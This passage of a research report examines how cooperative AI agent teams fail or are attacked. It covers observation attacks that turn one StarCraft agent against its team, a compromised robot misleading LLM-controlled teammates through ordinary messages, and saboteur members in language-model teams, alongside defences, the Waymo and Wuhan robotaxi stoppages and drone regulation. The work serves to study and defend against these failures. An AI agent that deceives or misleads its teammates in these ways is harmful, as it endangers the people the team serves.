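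Such a team can fail without any attacker. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) look for situations in which the agents' estimates of their total reward disagree. These estimates should be roughly equal because the agents share a reward. If one agent estimates 100 and another 20, they may be about to act on incompatible plans. In most of the configurations tested across four simulated environments, choosing test cases by this gap exposed more failures than random or genetic search. The check covers only the start of a mission, and it misses cases where the agents share the same wrong estimate.

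### One deceived member in a StarCraft team

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) reported what they believed was the first study of attacks on teams of this kind. In the strategy video game StarCraft II, a trained team of two "Stalkers" and three "Zealots" fought an enemy team of the same make-up. The attacker could alter only one Stalker's observations, a list of 96 numbers between −1 and 1.

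The researchers first trained a separate network to pick the actions by which that Stalker would harm its team most in the long run. A second program then altered the Stalker's observations until the Stalker's unchanged policy chose those actions. The alterations added up to only 8.3 on average over the 96 numbers.

| What determined the Stalker's actions | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
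| Its trained policy | 20.0 | 99.8% |
| Chance | 11.1 | 3.4% |
| The network trained to harm the team | 9.4 | 0% |
| Its trained policy, given false observations | 9.4 | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives the normal win rate as 98.9%, but the difference hardly matters here. The team already lost almost every game when the Stalker acted at random (second row), so most of the damage probably came from losing the use of one fighter in five against an equal enemy. The deceived Stalker often walked away and hid until its team was almost beaten. Lin and colleagues did not test a team of four, which would have separated the effect of losing a member from the harm a deceived member does to the others. They did sometimes see the Stalker lure teammates away.

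The second step of the attack also required access to the internals of the Stalker's network, which an outsider would rarely have. Lin and colleagues suggested defences, including training that treats every agent as a potential adversary, but did not test them.

### Physical robots and late messages

Later attackers needed less access. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues controlled one member of a team and misled the others only through its movements. They trained this member in simulation, transferred its policy to a real robot, and reported the first successful attack on a physical swarm that had learned to cooperate. An attacker who hijacks one robot could mislead the others in the same way, without tampering with their sensor readings.

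*Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (Smith, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most informative recent tests on physical machines, which involved no attacker. The researchers trained cars in simulation to share their positions and choose when to brake or change lanes, then ran the policies on cars one-tenth of normal size. Messages between these cars took 10 to 20 milliseconds, and the researchers gave a figure of 50 to 200 milliseconds for real road networks.

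Each car also had a "safety shield", which checks every command before the car carries it out. The shield uses a control barrier function, the kind of constraint on movement described earlier for keeping robots linked. If *h* is the margin beyond the minimum safe gap, the shield makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*k* × *h*

With *k* = 0.5 per second, a car may close the gap at up to 5 m/s when it has 10 m to spare, but at no more than 1 m/s when it has 2 m. A late message makes the gap look larger than it is, so Smith and colleagues widened the margins. They also delayed messages during training.

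| Team | Collisions on the model highway with 0, 1 and 2 obstacles | Collisions in 50 simulated runs, messages two steps late |
|---|---|---|
| Shield, and delays in training | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Shield, but no delays in training | 0, 1, 2 | 15 |
| Delays in training, but no shield | 1, 2, 3 | 42 |
| Random noise in training | 2, 3, 5 | 10 |

The hardware counts are small, and every team has exactly the same counts on a second track, which would be a surprising coincidence. The simulation is stronger evidence that the shield and the delays both helped. Two collisions occurred in the simulation despite the paper's "formal safety guarantees", which hold only while the errors stay within the assumed bounds. Teams that trained and drove with varying delays had no collisions in the simulation.

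Since 2020, researchers have moved from a video game to cars that can collide, and have begun to measure defences. The weakness in these cars is endogenous, because the learned policy acts on old information as if it were current. On a public road, people in other vehicles would suffer the derivative harm.

### Training against imaginary enemies

Shi and colleagues proposed in 2021 that developers add "imaginary enemies" to a team's training. Researchers call this adversarial training, and usually write its aim as

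max over *π* of (min over *α* of *J*(*π*, *α*))

where *π* is the team's policy, *α* is the enemy's and *J* is the team's total reward. In words, the developers look for the policy that does best against the enemy that harms it most. If one policy earns 20 normally and 2 under the worst attack, while another earns 18 and 12, this rule selects the second.

The objective in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) adds the team's normal reward to its worst-case reward, averaged over every possible set of compromised members. A team of ten has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 such sets, so preparing thoroughly for all of them is rarely practical.

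*UACER* (2025) describes the usual training loop for a single agent, which works in the same way for a team:

1. Hold the team's policy fixed and train the enemy to lower the team's reward.
2. Hold the enemy fixed and train the team to raise its reward.
3. Repeat both steps with the new policies.

This loop can be unstable. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained one drone to chase and another to escape. They explain that opponents trained directly against each other can forget old skills and repeat the same tactics in a cycle, as when each new tactic beats the last one but loses to an older one. Training each drone against a pool of earlier opponents gave better results, and the policies also worked in 42 flights with two real drones. These drones were opponents, so the flights did not test cooperation.

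A learner can also learn nothing from an enemy that is too strong. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a two-player game in which one of the partner's actions leaves the learner with −1 whatever the learner does. An enemy in the partner's place always picks that action, so the learner cannot tell which of its own actions are better. To avoid this, *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) limits the enemy to plausible deviations from normal behaviour.

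Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, measured how much adversarial training can achieve. Four simulated robots had to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid. They shared one network, and each observed only the 25 cells around it. When the attacker adapted along with the robots, the robots' policy collapsed into a nearly fixed choice of actions, so Ahmed used an attacker that did not change. Ahmed selected the version for release by its performance under attack rather than its normal score.

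| Training | Robots that reached their goals normally | Robots that reached their goals under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| With an imaginary enemy | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| The same, then fine-tuned to keep its choices steady under noise | 95.0% | 77.5% |

This is a large gain with almost no loss in normal performance. The fine-tuning helped mainly in the worst case, since it added only 2.4 percentage points on average across 21 attack settings.

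The attack was artificial, however. The robots' inputs were zeros and ones, for instance 1 for an obstacle and 0 for a free cell, and the strongest attack changed each value by at most 0.2. Rounding every value to the nearest whole number would have removed the attack, but Ahmed left the inputs unprocessed to study training alone. The 2.5% therefore measures how fragile the network was and is a poor guide to how easily someone could stop real robots.

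Other experiments found greater drawbacks. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) describes StarCraft tests in which mild preparation for changed conditions raised the share of games won, but stronger preparation made the team too cautious and lowered it again. Training also takes longer. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* reports that, for ten robots learning to gather in one place, a round of ordinary training took 0.61 seconds, while a round with each of four methods that prepare for enemies took 1.57 to 2.82 seconds.

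### Attacks that were missing from the training

A team that withstands one kind of disturbance may still fail under another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated drone swarms, robot hands, traffic lights and power grids. They trained about 3,000 teams and tested each in 27 ways, for a total of 82,620 experiments. How well a team coped with false observations did little to predict how well it coped with wrong actions or a changed environment. Coping with a small disturbance to every member also did not predict coping with a large disturbance to one.

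The second finding matters for security because an attacker is more likely to capture one drone than to disturb all of them slightly. A developer who adds mild noise to every drone's sensors in training may therefore have prepared the team for the less likely attack.

An attacker can also exploit how a team responds to an attack. The attack in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first disturbs one agent and then the teammates that move to protect it. Policies trained against attacks on single agents did not defend well against it. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents while disrupting their cooperation. The software repeatedly splits a team into two groups, hides from one group the readings that reveal the other, and alters actions so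 that the groups stop influencing each other. Agents trained this way did better than earlier robust teams against a range of attacks and when some members were missing.

### Making each member less dependent on the others

Developers can reduce how much each machine relies on its teammates instead of adding more enemies to the training. This helps against faults and attacks that nobody predicted. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* does this by adding a small penalty during training for actions that depend heavily on a robot's recent observations. A traitor's movements then have less influence on the rest of the team. The researchers tested the method on ten real palm-sized robots that had to gather in a 2 m by 2 m arena with an adversary present. The average reward was 14% higher than with the best rival method, although the robots had never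 trained against an enemy. In simulation, too large a penalty made agents ignore useful information and fail.

In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), real drones carried a load on cables, and no drone's policy used information about the other drones. When the researchers switched one off in flight, the rest compensated. In a test with three drones, this approach was slightly less accurate than a central controller, with a typical position error of 0.52 m compared with 0.45 m.

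Varying the size of the team during training also helps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), simulated drones trained this way kept working after teammates failed mid-task, even if no drone had failed during training. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a policy trained for three to five drones also worked on six real ones, though the hardest course had fewer obstacles for the six-drone team and one run on it ended half a metre from the goal.

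No drone misled its teammates in any of these three tests. Some tasks also allow little independence. Two robots lifting a table, for example, have to react to each other.

### Learning after deployment

Shi and colleagues also worried that teams that keep learning during use may develop in ways their owners did not want. This is still conjecture. In all the robot experiments above, the researchers stopped the learning before they tested the team, so they could not have observed such a change.

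Suppose delivery drones earn a point per parcel and lose ten for each near miss their sensors record. If the sensors on some drones become dirty and stop recording near misses, those drones will no longer lose points for flying close together. They will learn to do it because it saves time, and their recorded reward will rise as they become more dangerous. If the fleet shares its experience, drones with clean sensors may learn to do the same.

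*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 physical robots that train a common policy from shared experience while they work. One robot lost the link to a motion sensor and was collecting data again 13 minutes later, while the others carried on. When a robot's control program crashes, the system keeps the unfinished attempt at the task out of the training data. But a slightly misaligned sensor does not crash the program, so that robot's completed attempts would presumably go into the shared data like any others.

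Li, Mao and colleagues report the closest measured result. In their simulations, a team's ability to withstand disturbances kept changing after its normal performance had levelled off. Versions saved at a well-chosen earlier point did significantly better overall than the final ones. An owner who watches only normal performance could therefore miss a growing weakness. This finding concerns fragility during training and does not show that a team's purpose changes.

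### Frozen policies, runtime limits and staged updates

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the policy before deployment, so that the team runs the version the developers tested. The team can still send back data, and the developers can train a new version separately. They can test it before release on a fixed set of missions with known correct outcomes, including some under attack, and keep the old version in case they need to go back to it. However, a frozen team cannot adapt to a new building or a worn motor until the next release.

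Runtime limits, such as the shield on the model cars, also work on a policy that is still learning. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) presents such filters as a complement to robust training or a substitute for it. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) tested one on simulated teams of 40 to 100 robots that lost a fifth of their messages. No robots collided, and the filter changed fewer than 8% of the commands.

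That percentage could also serve as an alarm. If a filter normally changes 8% of commands and the figure rises to 20% after an update, the new policy depends more on the filter for safety. But a filter against collisions cannot detect a team that patrols the wrong area without hitting anything. To catch that, the owner has to compare what the team does with what it was meant to do. A filter also needs roughly correct positions, like the in-flight collision check in the previous section.

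With staged updates, the owner gives a new policy to a few machines first. This limits the damage from a bad version, but it leaves the team with a mix of policies that may conflict. Suppose robots with the old policy pass each other on the right and robots with the new one pass on the left. Two robots with the same version pass safely, but a mixed pair may collide. If a share *p* of a large fleet has the new version, the chance that a meeting between two robots involves both versions is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 18% when a tenth of the fleet has the update and 50% when half has it. Developers should therefore test mixed teams before a staged update, or update all the robots in one building together.

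### Teams directed by language models

Some newer robot teams cooperate through written messages. A language model plans each robot's actions and reads its teammates' reports, so the robots do not need to train together. But a model that readily accepts reports from other robots can pass on false ones as easily as useful ones.

*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) found that one compromised robot could use ordinary team messages to gradually draw the others away from their assigned roles. The effect could spread quickly and persist, and it was hard to notice from any one robot's behaviour. As with a captured drone, signatures would not prevent this.

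A model can check a claim before the robots act on it. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) studies this approach in a simulated warehouse with 3 to 12 robots. The same language model assigned the jobs and verified the claims, which risks a common-cause failure because the model may accept the same false claim in both roles. The robots could sense only two cells around them, so a claim about a distant aisle would need confirmation from a robot near that aisle.

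*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from an experiment without robots. Teams of language models ranked items by their usefulness for survival, and a member instructed to sabotage the ranking did little harm. The researchers suspect that discussion diluted the saboteur's view, just as it diluted the views of real experts. A robot, however, can drive into a blocked aisle because of a false report before any discussion can correct the report. A runtime limit that uses each robot's own sensors offers protection against collisions, at least.

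## Driverless taxis stopped by a power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic signals went dark across nearly a third of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis then stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, although nobody had attacked them. According to Waymo, cars were waiting for remote staff, who had received more requests than they could promptly answer.

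### A looser team than a swarm

Waymo's fleet is a much looser team than a swarm. The cars don't drive in formation or share a task, and each one steers using its own sensors. If one breaks down, the others can usually keep driving.

The cars also all run the same driving software, so they tend to react alike to an unfamiliar situation. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had warned about this shared software in an earlier filing. If each car has the driving experience of all the others, as Waymo says, it may also have their weaknesses. The cars use the same maps too, so if a map doesn't show that a road is closed, every car sent there may make the same mistake. When the software is unsure what to do, the car can ask for help from a remote assistance centre, which serves the whole fleet.

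The case is still relevant to the distinction between endogenous and derivative risk, because it shows that vehicles can fail together without exchanging messages. The weakness was endogenous, since Waymo had made its cars depend on a centre with limited capacity. The company lost some fares, but most of the harm was derivative and fell on emergency crews, bus passengers and other drivers. Shi and colleagues had listed traffic jams caused by driverless vehicles as a derivative risk in 2021.

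### From dark signals to stopped cars

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published soon after the power cut, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software requests a "confirmation check", and the car waits until a remote assistant approves the crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed.

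Waymo was slower to release other figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a January conference at which the company withheld them from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless passenger services. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the commission this timeline:

| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
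| From 12:00 | Some traffic signals fail |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning some cars because its own depots are losing power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the removal of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

The company said its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours, but the city's records suggest the problems began earlier. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 14:20, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. The surge in requests came more than two and a half hours later, so it probably does not explain every stop.

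Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, or about two per car. Describing a city hearing in March, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve a car in at least 63 cases.

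Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour. The total is also a poor measure of the obstruction because it counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. At the hearing, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

### When requests arrive faster than answers

Waymo has not published the number of requests either, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose 600 requests arrive each hour and staff can answer 300. The queue grows by 300 an hour, and each waiting car blocks a road. After one hour, the company suspends the service and requests fall to 100 an hour.

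| Time since the surge began | Requests received | Requests answered | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 hour | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 hours | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 750 | 750 | 0 |

A car that joins the queue at the one-hour mark waits an hour for an answer. The roads also stay blocked for another hour and a half after the suspension, because the staff must work through the backlog. This may be one reason most of the reports the city received came between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended its service.

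A real queue would grow more slowly as it got longer, because a waiting car sends no further requests. But stopped cars cause jams, which can put other cars in situations where they need help.

The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all 70 had served only the 829 cars in the blackout, each would have been responsible for about 12. That may be enough on a normal day, when few cars need help at the same time. But the power cut caused the same problem for hundreds of cars at once, so average demand was a poor guide to how many assistants Waymo needed.

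Lost mobile connections may also have delayed the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, and a car that cannot reach the centre has to wait just like one in the queue. Waymo blamed the backlog and did not mention lost connections.

### Ambulances, fire crews and buses

SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one vehicle. In seven incidents, a stationary Waymo car blocked a city transit vehicle, in one case delaying it by 41 minutes.

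At 17:14, dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near 7th Street, but a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 17:32, dispatchers sent firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another crew. A dispatcher who had called Waymo to have the car removed was still on hold at 17:53.

The hotline for emergency services had therefore become overloaded along with the assistance centre. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, including 53 minutes on one of them. That day, the fire department received 801 calls, 58% more than average. In the end, the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

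Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut had presented a "novel challenge", but the problems with its hotline were not entirely new. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to step in then too.

SFMTA acknowledged that it cannot fully separate the effect of the stopped cars from that of the power cut using its records, since the power cut would have caused jams anyway. It also thought many incidents went unrecorded because staff were busy with the emergency. The blocked ambulance and fire crews are the best evidence of harm, because in those cases a particular car was in the way.

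### Safe for one car, unsafe for a city

If a car's software cannot determine whether a junction is clear, waiting is usually safer for that car than crossing, and other drivers can go around it. But the danger to the city grows much faster than the number of stopped cars.

Suppose a fire engine has to pass ten junctions, each with two lanes it can use, and gets through unless stopped cars block both lanes at any one of them. If each lane is blocked 5% of the time, independently of the others, both lanes at a junction are blocked 0.25% of the time (0.05²), and the route is open about 98% of the time (0.9975¹⁰). With five times as many stopped cars, each lane is blocked 25% of the time and both are blocked 6.25%, so the route is open only about 52% of the time.

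Like the failsafes of the show drones, the cautious stop works only while most of the fleet is behaving normally. Engineers call the state that an automated car should reach when it cannot continue its trip a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who has written on the law of automated driving, proposed that the industry standard set a minimum for this state. A car that merely pauses in a live lane until help comes would not qualify; it would have to do something better, such as pull over. This would have kept many junctions clear, although a car already stuck in a jam may be unable to reach the kerb.

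### Wuhan: cars that lost their link

A second mass stoppage followed in China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 80 to 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads in Wuhan, according to Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Several vehicles rear-ended stopped taxis, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The car's emergency button brought no effective help. Police reported no injuries.

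The Ifeng article attributes the stoppage to the cars losing their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a preset response to stop where they were. This is plausible but unconfirmed. The police gave only a preliminary finding of a system failure, and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause.

If the explanation is right, extra staff would not have helped in Wuhan, because the cars could not contact them. Each car would have needed onboard software that could move it out of the traffic lane without help. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires the car's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

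Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan for about four months. Service resumed in August, but only in outlying districts with simpler traffic. This restriction reduces the harm another stoppage could do, but does not show that the company has fixed the fault.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo made two changes to address the overload. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to the whole fleet. Frances Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes product director Chinmay Jain as saying that cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

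The second change is more useful because it prevents the queue from forming. If it cut the 600 hourly requests in the illustration to 60, staff who can answer 300 an hour would have ample spare capacity. But it also makes the whole fleet depend on the same message. If staff mark the wrong area, or the signals come back on street by street, every car there has wrong information and must use its own cameras to correct it.

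Critics doubted that fixing this one problem was enough. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that called for new rules, and pointed to the improvements it had already made and its round-the-clock incident team. Koopman has the better argument, because an earthquake could combine dark traffic signals with blocked roads and failed phone networks, and a blackout message deals only with the traffic signals.

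At the March hearing, city officials complained that emergency crews had become a roadside assistance service for Waymo. The company's representatives accepted that it relied too much on emergency crews, and called its slow communication with the city unacceptable. They said Waymo did not immediately cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to bring passengers safely to their destinations.

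Waymo also said that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers do. This is a strong argument for the cars in everyday traffic, but it does not address the complaint about the power cut, because crash statistics do not include delays such as a patient waiting 40 minutes for an ambulance.

### New rules in California

California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, adopted new rules in April 2026. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Lear Zhou, 2026) reports that companies must respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also order driverless cars out of an area electronically. The rules on emergency response took effect on 1 July.

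On 30 September, the governor signed another law, Senate Bill 1246. It allows fines of up to $10,000 if driverless cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The ambulance delay in December would have exceeded this generous time limit. However, a car could hold up a fire engine for 25 minutes, long enough for a fire to spread through a building, without exceeding it.

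An earlier version of the bill would have required one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles, or about 276 people for 829 cars. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that such a ratio ignores how often the cars need help. The objection is fair, since better software can shorten the queue as effectively as more staff. A rule could instead require a company to show how quickly it can respond when most of its cars in a city request help at once.

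San Francisco had asked for similar measures, including emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows and exercises with city agencies to test them. It wanted the CPUC to address disaster planning early. The CPUC's first proposed decision, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), instead covers exemptions, permits and airports, but the proceeding remains open.

### Later disruptions

No comparable blackout appears to have tested Waymo's changes yet, but dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio park after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The mayor then asked the state for standards that cover major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*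 (2026). The crowds were predictable, so the stranding was a failure of planning more than of driving software.

In November, the DMV ordered all of Waymo's cars off California's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to encounters with construction zones on one freeway, Highway 101. When cars share software, a regulator has reason to restrict all of them because of what a few have done.

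A storm flooded Bay Area streets a day after that order. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at around 11:00, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still caused jams on flooded streets. Waymo responded sooner than in December, when it suspended service almost an hour after requests began to surge. But it had a weather forecast to act on, and an earthquake would give it no time to take cars off the road first.

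## The 2018 drone attack on Russian bases in Syria, and rules against misuse

On the night of 5 to 6 January 2018, somebody sent 13 armed drones towards two Russian bases in western Syria, ten to the Hmeimim air base and three to the naval facility at Tartus. Unlike the owners of show drones and driverless taxis, whoever sent them intended harm, so making the team more reliable would only have made it more dangerous.

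### What is known about the attack

Most of the details come from the Russian Defence Ministry, which was a party to the war. RFE/RL's *Russia Says 13 Drones Used In Attack On Its Air Base* (2018) cites the ministry as saying that the attack caused no casualties or damage. The ministry said that Pantsir air defence systems had shot down seven drones and that electronic warfare units, which jam or falsify radio signals, had dealt with the other six.

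DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* describes the drones as improvised and homemade. It also says the ministry published photographs of downed drones and held a briefing on 11 January. The photographs are good evidence that drones came down, but they do not show which defence stopped each one.

Accounts differ on how close the drones came. The ministry said, in a statement quoted by The New Arab, that Russian forces detected them "at a significant distance". Defense Update, a defence news site, reported that some reached the perimeter of the air base, where Pantsir and machine-gun fire brought down three. Both could be true if Russian forces detected the drones early but did not hit some of them until they were near the base.

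The origin of the attack is also disputed. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Russia said the drones had flown more than 50 km from rebel-held Idlib province, and Turkey and the United States both denied involvement. Later that year, a Russian official named Fomin accused the United States directly. He claimed that an American Poseidon-8 reconnaissance aircraft had steered the drones manually once they met Russian radio interference, according to DW's *Russia says US helped drones target Russians*.

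This claim deserves caution. Steering the drones by hand would have required working radio links while Russian units were trying to disrupt them. Fomin also said that Russian forces had landed all six captured drones safely, but the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reported that three of the six detonated.

### Launched together or cooperating?

There is little published evidence that the 13 drones cooperated, although several writers called them a swarm. A news report in the Small Wars Journal archive mentions satellite navigation, which lets each drone fly to its destination without communicating with the others. Such drones can still arrive together if they take off on a common timetable.

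A drone that changed course or took over a target after another was lost would be better evidence of cooperation, but none of these accounts describes this. If Fomin was right, the drones had a shared controller for the last part of the flight. Otherwise they probably shared only a plan, like the drones in a light show but without a ground control station monitoring them.

A much larger attack in 2025 also relied on people to coordinate its drones. On 1 June, Ukraine's security service used 117 drones against several Russian airfields, and President Zelensky said that each drone had its own operator. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. US officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed. Videos and satellite images showed several bombers wrecked in the attack.

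Software has also begun to coordinate drones in combat, on a smaller scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. People chose the target and authorised the attack, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes among themselves.

| | Syria, January 2018 | Russian airfields, June 2025 | Swarmer software in Ukraine |
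|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 13 | 117 | Usually 3 |
| Coordination | Probably a shared plan | One operator per drone | Software, after people approved the attack |
| Damage | None, according to Russia | About 10 aircraft destroyed, according to US officials | No independent total |

The attack on the airfields did far more documented damage than the one in Syria, apparently with drones that did not cooperate with one another. A rule against autonomous swarms would therefore not cover some of the most harmful uses of drones in large numbers. Cooperation mainly reduces how many people an attack requires, which could matter a great deal to a small group with few trained pilots.

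### When the owner is the danger

The risk to the bases was purely derivative. If the drones had reached their targets, every part of the team would have worked as its owner wished. Encryption and certificates would not have protected the people on the ground, because they protect whoever owns the team. Software that checks whether an order comes from headquarters works the same way for any owner, including an attacker.

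Shi and colleagues listed the "saturated strike", a precise long-range attack by many machines at once, among the military benefits of unmanned teams. They also considered this ability a danger, because extremist organisations and criminal gangs could exploit such teams.

The drones in Syria had endogenous weaknesses from their owner's point of view, since Russian units could interfere with their radio signals. These weaknesses made the people at the bases safer, and most of the improvements in the earlier cases would have removed that protection. A team that notices false satellite positions, keeps working when its links fail and replaces lost members is better at searching a collapsed building, but it is also harder to stop when it carries weapons.

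Drones that resist interference are more likely to get past a defence. Suppose that interference removes six of 13 drones, as Russia said it did, and that guns and missiles stop each of the remaining seven with a probability of 95%. If these chances are independent, the defence stops all seven about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). If the drones resist interference, the guns and missiles have to stop all 13, and the chance of that is about 51% (0.95¹³).

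Interference can also affect every drone within range at once, which guns cannot. The defender can then exploit the shared weakness that brought down hundreds of show drones. But if the drones all resist the signal, the defender may stop none of them this way.

One possible compromise is to harden civilian drones against everyone except the police, whose signed stop command they would have to obey. This could work for a lawful drone that strays over an airport, but an attacker who builds a drone from parts would leave the function out. Anyone who stole the police key could also bring down every lawful fleet in the area.

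### Rules for buying and flying drones

China, the European Union and the United States all regulate who may own and fly a civilian drone. The table gives the main rules but omits many exceptions.

| Measure | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Owners of all civilian drones register under their real names | Operators register if a drone weighs at least 250 g or has a camera, except for toys | Owners register all drones for commercial use, and recreational ones over 250 g |
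| Remote identification | Drones send identifying data automatically in flight | Most newer models and all higher-risk flights need it | Drones that need registration broadcast their identity, except in approved areas |
| Sales and exports | Some models need an export licence, and exporters may not knowingly supply any civilian drone for military or terrorist use | Some more capable models need an export licence | Since December 2025, regulators have stopped approving most new foreign-made models |
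| Action against a drone in flight | Only authorised bodies may own or use counter-drone equipment | Member states decide who may act | Certain federal agencies may act, and a law of December 2025 extends this to trained state and local police |

Registration links a drone to a person, but an attacker can fly without registering. China has tried to prevent this with a mandatory standard, in force since May 2026, that requires a new drone to stay locked until its owner registers it. The lock should stop buyers from flying an unmodified drone without registering it. It does not stop people from flying older models or homemade drones like those used in Syria, and an attacker can also get around it by registering under a false name or using a stolen drone.

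**Remote identification** makes a drone broadcast an identifier by radio, like a number plate, usually along with its position. An attacker can switch it off, so it rarely identifies the most dangerous drones directly, but it can still help by identifying the harmless ones.

Suppose that 1,000 lawful drones and one hostile drone pass a power station in a month, and that the hostile one broadcasts nothing. If 5% of the lawful drones are also silent, the guards see 51 silent drones, and only about 2% of their alarms are for a real attacker. If only one lawful drone is silent, 50% are. The measure therefore becomes more useful against lawbreakers as more people obey it. But an attacker may instead broadcast a false identity, as in the Sybil attacks on exploring drones, so the guards need a way to verify the broadcasts.

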